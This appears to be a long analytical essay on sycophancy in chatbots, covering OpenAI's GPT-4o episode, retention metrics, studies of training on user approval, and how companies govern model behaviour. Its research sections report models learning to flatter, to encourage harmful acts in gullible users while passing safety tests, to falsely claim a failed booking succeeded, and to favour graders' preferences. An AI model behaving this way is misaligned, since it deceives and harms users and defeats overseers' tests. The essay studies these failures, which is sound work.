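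The cards do report on emotional reliance, which OpenAI began testing in October 2025. Simulated users now hold long, difficult conversations with the model, and a grader checks every reply. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the policy in 95.3 percent of replies, compared with 91.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 98.5 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test covers one of the most serious dangers of a sycophantic model, but it doesn't replace a sycophancy test, because a model can encourage people to see their friends and still praise everything they write.

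OpenAI has improved its other tests. The GPT-5.6 card includes forecasts from replayed ChatGPT conversations, including one that replies breaking the mental health policy would become about 40 percent rarer than with GPT-5.5. Live experiments have changed as well. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test of emotional reliance, though the difference was within the range of chance. OpenAI then looked for harmful replies during its online experiments, found no increase and released the model. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave live results more weight than a doubt from another source, but this time it had checked the replies themselves as well as whether people liked them.

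It is hard to tell whether behaviour can now block a launch, because companies rarely announce the models they decide not to release. The clearest sign is in the GPT-6 Astra card. Before OpenAI staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to go through new alignment tests that could block this use. OpenAI introduced the tests amid concern about agents that break into systems or exceed their instructions, so they are little evidence of whether the company would stop the launch of an excessively charming chatbot.

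There is little public evidence about the alpha phase or how much weight hands-on testing carries. The Model Behavior team, which had raised concerns about the update, is no longer a separate team.

OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to communicate changes to ChatGPT. Its May post said that it hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, although Altman had posted about it on X. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* now record even small changes, such as which models the voice mode can consult, and the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol came with its own safety document. Outside researchers still have trouble keeping track of changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT models behave over 20-turn conversations, found that the same API endpoint reversed its behaviour within two months. OpenAI's promise covered ChatGPT but not the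 API, and auditors need to know about changes to both because their findings can go out of date that quickly.

In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 the company said it had "changed how we use feedback". It didn't describe the change, so outsiders can't check the most important fix.

### Code Orange and code red

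GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional ideas. Many users disliked it and found it cold. Some felt they had lost a friend, partly because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day it released GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that companies should give people at least several months to switch models. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days.

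In mid-October Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again for those who wanted it. OpenAI kept another promise from the first statement by letting users choose a personality, such as friendly, candid or quirky. This is a reasonable way to serve people who want different things, but it also lets users choose warmth when a colder answer would be better for them.

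The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo with a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year.

On December 1, Altman followed this with a "code red". Google had just released Gemini 3, and its Gemini assistant had reached 650 million monthly users in October, Goldman reported. In a memo, Altman asked for better speed, reliability and personalisation, and he delayed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Newsday. He also called for better use of user signals, seven months after such a signal had helped to produce HH.

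These goals don't require flattery. A faster ChatGPT that answers more questions correctly should attract more people, and most of the code red was about that kind of improvement. But if two candidates were ready in December, and one was warmer, slightly worse at disagreeing with people, and brought 2 percent more users back each day, a team short of its 5 percent target would have a strong reason to choose it. OpenAI had faced the same trade-off with HH in April.

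### Are return visits a sign of usefulness?

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defends the company's interest in return visits. It says that OpenAI doesn't measure success by clicks or time spent, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The company does track how often people come back, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. On this view, people who get real help will subscribe for the long term, so the company and its users want the same thing. The post also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

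Counting return visits is better than counting minutes of use. Someone who gets a clear answer about a tax form in two minutes and comes back a month later with another question is a success by OpenAI's measure, but a company that wanted long sessions would consider them a poor customer.

HH, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, shows that more return visits don't necessarily mean a better model. People were more likely to return to it daily, yet OpenAI soon judged it unfit for release. Return visits rise when an assistant is useful, but also when it is flattering or when a lonely person has come to depend on it, so a product team can't tell from the count alone why people are coming back.

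OpenAI could reply that the HH test was short, and that flattery loses its appeal over time while usefulness keeps it. This is plausible for many users and is a good argument for measuring whether users return over months. But it isn't true of everyone, as OpenAI learned when it tried to retire GPT-4o a second time.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, the number is over 800,000. Both figures understate how many people might have wanted the model, because OpenAI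 had offered it only to paying customers since August.

The devoted users who remained begged Altman to keep GPT-4o and sent thousands of messages to the live chat of a podcast on which he appeared. They complained that GPT-5.2 was cold and that its safeguards discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had considered such feedback when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Both models let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, but many of the protesters did not consider these controls a substitute for GPT-4o.

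These customers had kept using an older, less accurate model for six months and had paid for access to it, which weakens the claim that long-term subscriptions show a product is good for people. Some may have benefited. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, but that losing it could cause something like grief. A company can't tell from subscription records which customers it is helping and which it has made dependent.

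Some users tried to replace GPT-4o by training other models on its answers, which they could still get through the API. These models would probably learn the flattery along with the warmth, because the users would choose the answers they had liked.

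## What training on approval does to models and users

Users who rebuild GPT-4o from the answers they liked are training on approval, as companies do on a much larger scale. The usual worry about this practice rests on three premises:

1. People approve of what feels good now, even if it harms them later.
2. Companies reward models for winning approval.
3. Training teaches a model to do whatever wins approval.

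If all three claims hold, models will become worse for people while getting higher ratings. Companies clearly reward approval, as Meta did with hearts and OpenAI with thumbs ratings. The claims about people and about training need more evidence, and several teams have tested them in experiments.

### How flattering advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, side with the user. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average. Most of the models are from GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones may do better.

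The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit users had blamed them and GPT-4o had not, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

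| Measure | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

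Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery.

People's judgements did not change significantly when the tone was neutral instead of warm, or when they were told that a human had written the reply. So a product team that removes the exclamation marks and compliments but does not change the model's verdict will probably not fix the problem. Users may even find the problem harder to spot, since participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and the effect was stronger in people who thought the adviser was objective.

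The experiments had no neutral reply, because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Without one, the effect of flattery can't be separated from the effect of criticism. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault, so some of the participants who felt more in the right may have been right. Everyone answered straight after a single conversation, and some may have apologised later anyway. But companies also collect thumbs-up ratings straight after a conversation, and at that point participants preferred the reply that made them less willing to apologise.

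Ratings from real use show the same pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The team, led by Anthropic researchers, looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to Claude, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

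The team also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it. So users mark a model down for harm they have noticed, but their ratings can't reflect harm that comes after they rate or that they never recognise.

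This evidence has weaknesses too. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. Claude's classifications fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, and the team did not settle on a cause. Training on approval may have been making Claude worse, users may have begun to confide in Claude more, or different users may have been leaving ratings.

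### When preference training increases agreement

Even if people sometimes prefer flattery, a model trained on their preferences won't necessarily flatter more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when it will. They considered questions in which the user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns one reward and every correction another, and their result becomes:

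new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

Here β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20 percent of the time, and agreeing gets a reward of 1.0 while correcting the claim gets 0.5. Training raises the rate of agreement to 29 percent with β at 1, and to 65 percent with β at 4. If the model knows the subject well and initially agrees only 0.1 percent of the time, training with β at 4 raises the rate to just 0.7 percent. If corrections get a higher reward than agreement, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

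In practice, answers of the same kind earn different rewards. When training is mild (small β), only the average reward for each kind matters. When training is strong (large β), a few exceptionally appealing wrong answers can outweigh many good corrections. Mild training could therefore reduce sycophancy while strong training with the same reward model increases it.

To measure how often agreement scores higher in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more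 answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others.

The reward models scored corrections higher on most of these factual questions, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't fully separate what is better from what is merely more agreeable. That may be true of some questions.

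Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test on personal questions. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that confirm a dubious belief or make a decision for the user. They then used an Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select from up to 32 answers to each prompt. This did not substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering answers, so a reward based on more than users' ratings can evidently avoid making the problem worse.

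Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. They didn't test this. If they are right, thumbs ratings from users should produce more sycophancy than ratings from hired reviewers, who have no stake in the user's opinion.

Other training can counteract sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite studies in which larger models were more sycophantic. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which larger size and training for reasoning both made models more resistant to sycophancy, while alignment tuning made them more sycophantic. A company that adds a thumbs reward to a strong reasoning model may therefore see less harm than one that adds it to a small chat model.

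### A model that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in which users' ratings were the only reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round they collected new ratings for the updated model, much as Cursor does with real programmers.

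Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style chats, some simulated users wanted support for drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to encourage them. In a booking task, the model's tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users reacted badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

In those first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy chats so that only 2 percent of users rewarded it. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while giving appropriate advice to the other 98 percent. It distinguished the two groups by descriptions of their character, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The result held even when the researchers did not tell the model outright that a user was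 gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why 2 percent of users is enough. Suppose those susceptible users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of caution. A model that is always cautious gets approval 98 percent of the time, while one that adapts to each user gets it 100 percent of the time. The gain is small, but the adaptive model loses no approval from other users because it stays cautious with them. An assistant that remembers past chats has similar clues about who will welcome bad advice.

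The attempts at repair went poorly:

- **Adding safety data.** Even when standard safety examples made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, the model remained harmful in therapy chats. It did score better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the conversations.** A second AI model removed harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.
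- **Testing the finished model.** The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same on the public tests as it had before training, because those tests contained few of the cues that set it off.

The experiment shows that training can teach a model to identify and exploit a small group of users, but not how often this happens in real products. Another AI model simulated the users, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic because its users had a good experience after taking up a harmful habit such as smoking. Companies also combine approval with other rewards, and the models that Meta trained on real users' heart reactions had much milder faults. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was so widespread that users noticed it within days, but a model that flattered only a few susceptible people could go undetected for much longer.

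### Competing for customers, voters and readers

Many businesses want approval from an audience rather than from the person using the model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different backgrounds chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In one version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

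This second version raised the models' win rates against their untrained versions from 50 percent to between 50.5 and 57.5 percent. GPT-4o then checked the messages for deception and other harms. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
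| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6 percent more disinformation in Qwen's posts. That increase is also large in absolute terms, but others are tiny. Each test covered 1,024 items, and Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both training methods. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate.

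The faults were ordinary. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was at least 78. The models made these errors despite instructions to be truthful.

Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, so the gain in persuasion was real. But deception can't explain much of it, because Llama's win rate in sales rose by almost 6 points while misleading claims increased by only 3 in every 1,000 pitches. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, the model mainly learned to write more appealing pitches, and the false claims were a side effect.

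### Where approval is a good guide

El and Zou's sales result fits a more general objection to the argument, which is that people usually approve of good work. They like explanations they can follow and code that runs, and a company that ignored their reactions would lose useful information. In the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, people often pointed out errors that an AI model had missed.

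Training on approval works best when users can see a failure before they give a rating. Programming is the clearest case, because users rate a program that crashes badly even if the model's replies are pleasant. This may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues found so little disempowerment potential in conversations about software. But visible failures help only if the reward counts them, as Composer's broken tool calls showed.

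Replacing users with expert graders doesn't remove the problem either. In another 2024 study, cited by Williams and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found that preference training taught models to mislead hired evaluators about factual and coding questions. A model can adapt to an AI grader as well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

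Hired graders have one advantage over users, which is that a model normally has no information about the grader who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on graders in general. Users reveal personal details in the conversation, and the model can learn to tailor its flattery to each user.

The argument is therefore strongest for personal advice, where no test can settle who is right and users rate the advice before they see its consequences. Personal advice is also where people most often want to hear that they are right.

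### Asking users later

One proposed remedy is to wait before asking users for approval, because someone who sends an angry message that the assistant wrote may be pleased at first and regret it days later. Cheng and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues recommend training for longer-term outcomes, though neither team tested it.

Users rated conversations with Claude poorly when they regretted what they had done, so asking for ratings later should catch more such cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings, and asking them a month later would help only if they had discovered the truth by then. Delay also makes the data older and harder to trace to one answer.

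Models may also learn to manipulate long-term approval. If a model's reward depends on what the user thinks a month later, training can reward it for changing what the user will want by then, for instance by making the user more dependent on it. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long periods improves. They tried rewards over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to show whether they are right.

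### Using approval as a limit

A company could also treat approval as a minimum instead of a goal. It might require a new model's approval rating to be no more than two points below the old model's, and then choose the most accurate model that meets this condition, so that extra flattery gives a model no advantage. But the minimum could still rule out a more honest model that people like less, just as many users liked GPT-5 less than GPT-4o. The company therefore has to decide how much approval it is willing to lose.

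Shapira and colleagues put the limit on agreement itself. Their rule is that training must not make a model more likely to endorse a false belief than it was before. They prove that the smallest change to standard training that achieves this is a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × agreement

In the earlier example, where agreeing earned 0.5 more than correcting, λ would be 0.5. Both kinds of answer would then earn the same reward, so the model would keep agreeing 20 percent of the time. This penalty leaves the model as sycophantic as it was at the start, so a company that wants less sycophancy needs a larger penalty.

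The evidence for this remedy is mostly theoretical. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several answers. The penalty also needs a detector that can recognise both a false belief and agreement with it. As with OpenAI's sycophancy grader, the model may learn subtler flattery that the detector misses.

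### Better tests before release

Companies can test for sycophancy without changing the reward. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) links to two public sets of sycophancy tests that any developer can run, and Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such tests before release. They cost little to run and would probably have caught GPT-4o's general flattery. But they aren't enough, because models can learn to target particular users, as Williams and colleagues showed.

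A better test would give the model the same request from two users, one who seems independent and one who seems dependent on the assistant, and compare the answers. Testers could also dispute the model's correct answers in later messages, since *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites evidence that models give in more readily to a casual objection in conversation than to the same argument presented side by side with their own. A test that only asks one factual question at a time will miss both differences in how the model treats users and its tendency to give in.

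### Rewarding honesty directly

OpenAI has published the most encouraging result. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small number of these conversations into ordinary RL and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and the same amount of RL compute. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking, health advice and sycophancy.

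The improvement spread beyond the subjects used in training. A model trained on these traits only in health conversations also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking, while one trained without any health or science conversations improved on health tests. ChatGPT's goblins spread in a similar way, but here the spread was useful.

The trained model was also harder to corrupt. Prompts to adopt a harmful character lowered its scores less than the comparison model's, and it still responded normally to helpful instructions. Further training on bad medical advice also degraded it less, but the comparison model in that test had received no RL, so ordinary RL may explain part of the difference.

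The count of 44 doesn't show how large the improvements were, and they aren't all independent, because many of the evaluations measure related things. More importantly for product teams, the experiment did not test what happens when a reward for honesty competes with one for approval. OpenAI could test this by adding the same thumbs reward to both models' training and comparing how sycophantic they become. If the model trained on beneficial traits stayed honest, a company could learn from its users' reactions with much less risk.

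## Who decides what the model should value

Suppose OpenAI ran that test and found a way to keep a model honest while it learned from users' ratings. Someone would still have to decide how frank the model should be when people prefer gentler answers. Inside a company, that depends on four powers:

1. writing the behaviour specification;
2. choosing the rewards for training and how much each one counts;
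3. choosing what offline evaluations and A/B tests measure;
4. approving or blocking a launch.

A company can publish its specification and keep everything else private, but the specification affects the model users get only through the other three powers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though its Model Spec ruled out sycophancy.

The choice of metrics is the easiest of the four to overlook. If the people who approve launches see only retention, waiting time, cost and safety flags, they may choose a more flattering model. Whoever picked those metrics months earlier made that possible, perhaps without thinking about flattery.

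Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text, according to the company's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The post doesn't name anyone with final authority.

Less is public about the other three. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, gives some information about the second. The team that trains OpenAI's agents defines what they should be able to do, builds the training signal and runs the experiments. Combining these jobs is efficient, since the people who designed a reward usually know where it might fail, but it also means that the team helps judge whether the model has met the team's own target. Outsiders can't easily check the training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university index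 of AI companies' openness, gave OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires this data. OpenAI had said that the data included information from users, trainers and researchers, but that doesn't show how much users' reactions count.

### Three specifications on engagement and wellbeing

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come only from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines on matters such as tone, which context can change even without an explicit instruction.

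A root rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) bars the model from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In the accompanying example, a user short of money asks about upgrading, and the model replies that the free plan may be enough.

This rule limits the goals a model may pursue, but a model can become more engaging without having engagement as a goal. Meta's model, for example, became more cheerful because cheerful replies earned hearts. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI reads the rule more broadly, as a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone at OpenAI therefore has to judge which time spent in ChatGPT benefits users. OpenAI also tracks return visits, which the commitment doesn't explicitly cover, so a team trying to raise daily use by 5 percent would not obviously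 be breaking it.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard has a practical advantage over counting hours of use, because a company can ask people whether they endorse their reliance. A programmer may be glad to have stopped memorising commands, while a student may regret having stopped writing essays. People who had become dependent on Claude's approval would give less reliable answers.

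Under Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, models should discourage patterns that create excessive dependence or emotional attachment, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models.

The three companies also have to decide whose instructions the model should follow when a business that builds on it wants something its users don't. Anthropic and Microsoft call such a business an operator, and OpenAI calls it a developer. All three generally put the business's instructions above the user's. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* gives Microsoft's order as absolute constraints first, then the operator's policies, then the user's preferences. This ranking makes sense for products like the maths tutor in one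 of the Model Spec's examples, which has to keep giving hints even though the student demands the solution.

But a business can bring in its commercial aims the same way. The Model Spec's ban on pursuing revenue applies to OpenAI and other model companies, not to businesses that use their models. In another of its examples, the correct response is for a store's assistant to steer a customer away from a competitor's product. The maker of a companion app could likewise instruct the model to keep people talking.

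Each document sets some limit on this. OpenAI's text rules out manipulation and undermining human autonomy. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does, but not turn it against the basic interests of the people it is talking to. Microsoft's list of things no operator can unlock includes "harmful manipulation at scale", according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Emotional attachment doesn't appear in that account of the list. An operator instruction such as "be affectionate, and end every reply with a question" would be hard to classify under any of the three.

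### Authorship, training and tests

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Staff from many departments | A small team led by the philosopher Amanda Askell, with comments from outside experts and from Claude models | Microsoft AI, after consulting experts, businesses and focus groups |
| Use in training | Yes, though training can lag behind the text | Yes, including to generate training examples | Not yet; a revised version is due to guide models from 2027 |
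| Tests of compliance | Model Spec Evals, plus separate tests of sycophancy, style and safety | Automated audits, reported with new models | Humanist AI Evaluations, beginning with 15 behaviours |

OpenAI aims to keep the Spec no more than about three months ahead of what its models do. If a model's behavior differs from the Spec because of something training taught by accident, the company treats this as a serious bug and changes one or the other. It also regularly updates the Spec for new products. The Spec and the products therefore influence each other, and a product team can bring about a new rule by building something the Spec doesn't cover. This is sensible for a feature such as voice, but when a model complies with a rule, a reader can't tell whether the rule came before or after the training. Comparing the dated versions of the Spec that OpenAI publishes would help.

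Model Spec Evals is designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. This works well for detecting rules that have had no effect, but it can miss occasional violations of a rule that the model usually follows. With five examples per rule, a model that breaks a rule in 10 percent of relevant conversations would pass all five 59 percent of the time. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved from model to model, and acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

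Outsiders can run such tests too, because the specifications are public. *SpecEval* (2025) checks whether three things agree: a company's specification, its model's answers, and the company's own models' verdicts on those answers. Disagreement means that the model behaves badly by its maker's standard or that the standard is unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned to treat constant praise as warmth may write a flattering answer and then approve it. Testing answers also cannot verify a company's promise about what it optimises for, because that would require seeing the rewards used in training.

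Microsoft's planned tests come closest to everyday product behaviour. InfoCom describes scenarios in which a user seeks an emotional bond and the model has to be clear that it is artificial. In others, a user wants the model to make a high-stakes personal decision, and it should decline. Other tests check for false reassurance. Graders break each behaviour into smaller traits and score those. Microsoft concedes that the behaviours can conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human wellbeing.

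Microsoft had spent five to six months writing its Code when Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, promised Reuters that "it's going to be used to train the models that we build", according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Before that training, Microsoft held a six-week public consultation. It asked where the language was too loose to evaluate and how to make "human flourishing" more concrete, ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports. Those are the right questions, because a post-training team can't reward flourishing until someone has defined it. The consultation did not cover how much weight that reward would get.

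Google publishes guidelines for its Gemini app, which mostly list harmful outputs to avoid. Meta has been more open about rewards than about rules, since Han and colleagues published their exact reward weights. In August 2025 Reuters reported that leaked internal standards had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Review by several departments therefore does not guarantee a good rule. Publishing this one would probably have exposed the problem within a day.

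### OpenAI's reorganisations

The people at OpenAI who shape and check model behaviour have moved several times since the GPT-4o update. According to Ammon News, the Model Behavior team joined Post Training in August 2025 and began reporting to that group's leader, Max Schwarzer, while the team's founder, Joanne Jang, left to start a group that would invent new interfaces.

OpenAI's Personality & Model Behavior team now belongs to a larger group called Personal AGI, and the company lists the team's vacancies under post-training. The team's job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, mentions a particular interest in how individual users want ChatGPT to behave, and in models that feel "uniquely tailored" to each user. That brings the team's work closer to a product team's goals. It is harder to tell from the advertisement whether the team could still object to a model that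 users loved.

OpenAI reorganized its safety teams in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily.

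The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its own story on August 18 and apologised. It said that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team, but that the team had not otherwise changed. The leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Jain.

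Chen argued for the July change on the grounds that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety researcher who sees a reward while the post-training team is still designing it can suggest a different one in an afternoon. If the researcher first sees the finished model a week before launch, the company must either delay the product or accept the fault. OpenAI found the goblins too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5, and earlier contact between the people who design rewards and the people who look for odd behaviour might have prevented that.

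Critics quoted by The Next Web reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. They can point to the safety teams OpenAI has closed. It dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, when co-leader Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and it has also disbanded its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams. Those teams worked mainly on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, so their closure has little direct bearing on whether ChatGPT flatters people, but Leike was complaining about the same conflict between safety and products.

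The April 2025 episode suggests that separation does little without a veto, since the Model Behavior team was still separate when OpenAI overruled its doubts. A team with a veto can stop a model even from inside research. An outsider could better judge the new structure by knowing whether anyone can block a launch against the wishes of the executive responsible for shipping it, and who hears the appeal when a warning is overruled. OpenAI's public statements about the reorganisation don't settle either point. If the people who train models and the people who check them both answer to the research leadership, those leaders will settle most disputes between them. They will understand both sides well, but they will also want the new model released.

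### Users, experts or executives?

The case for letting users decide is that they know their own lives. A lawyer may want every caveat while a novelist wants none, and no committee can anticipate what each user will want. The Model Spec leans this way, placing as many rules as possible at the level that users can change without explicitly asking. It also gives developers "broad latitude", on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose business to competitors.

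The theory that competition will remove bad behaviour works where people pick their own assistant. But a customer disputing a charge has to use the chatbot their bank chose, and the bank may prefer one that makes customers give up. Competition also won't remove behaviour that people like at first but later regret, which is the main problem with training on approval.

Expert designers are meant to notice such harms. OpenAI based the principles it added for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 on developmental science and outside advice, according to its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Few people would want teenagers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to decide how a chatbot should talk to a lonely 14-year-old. But the company chooses the experts and decides which of their recommendations to adopt. Their expertise also doesn't settle product decisions. A psychologist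 may be able to say that constant praise makes a teenager more dependent, but psychology doesn't determine how many daily users a company should give up to prevent this.

Company leaders currently decide what a model should value. They have all the relevant information, the company is answerable in court for what they release, and they can withdraw a model within a day. OpenAI openly lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of the three goals at the start of its Model Spec. But it also argues for limiting its own role, writing that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

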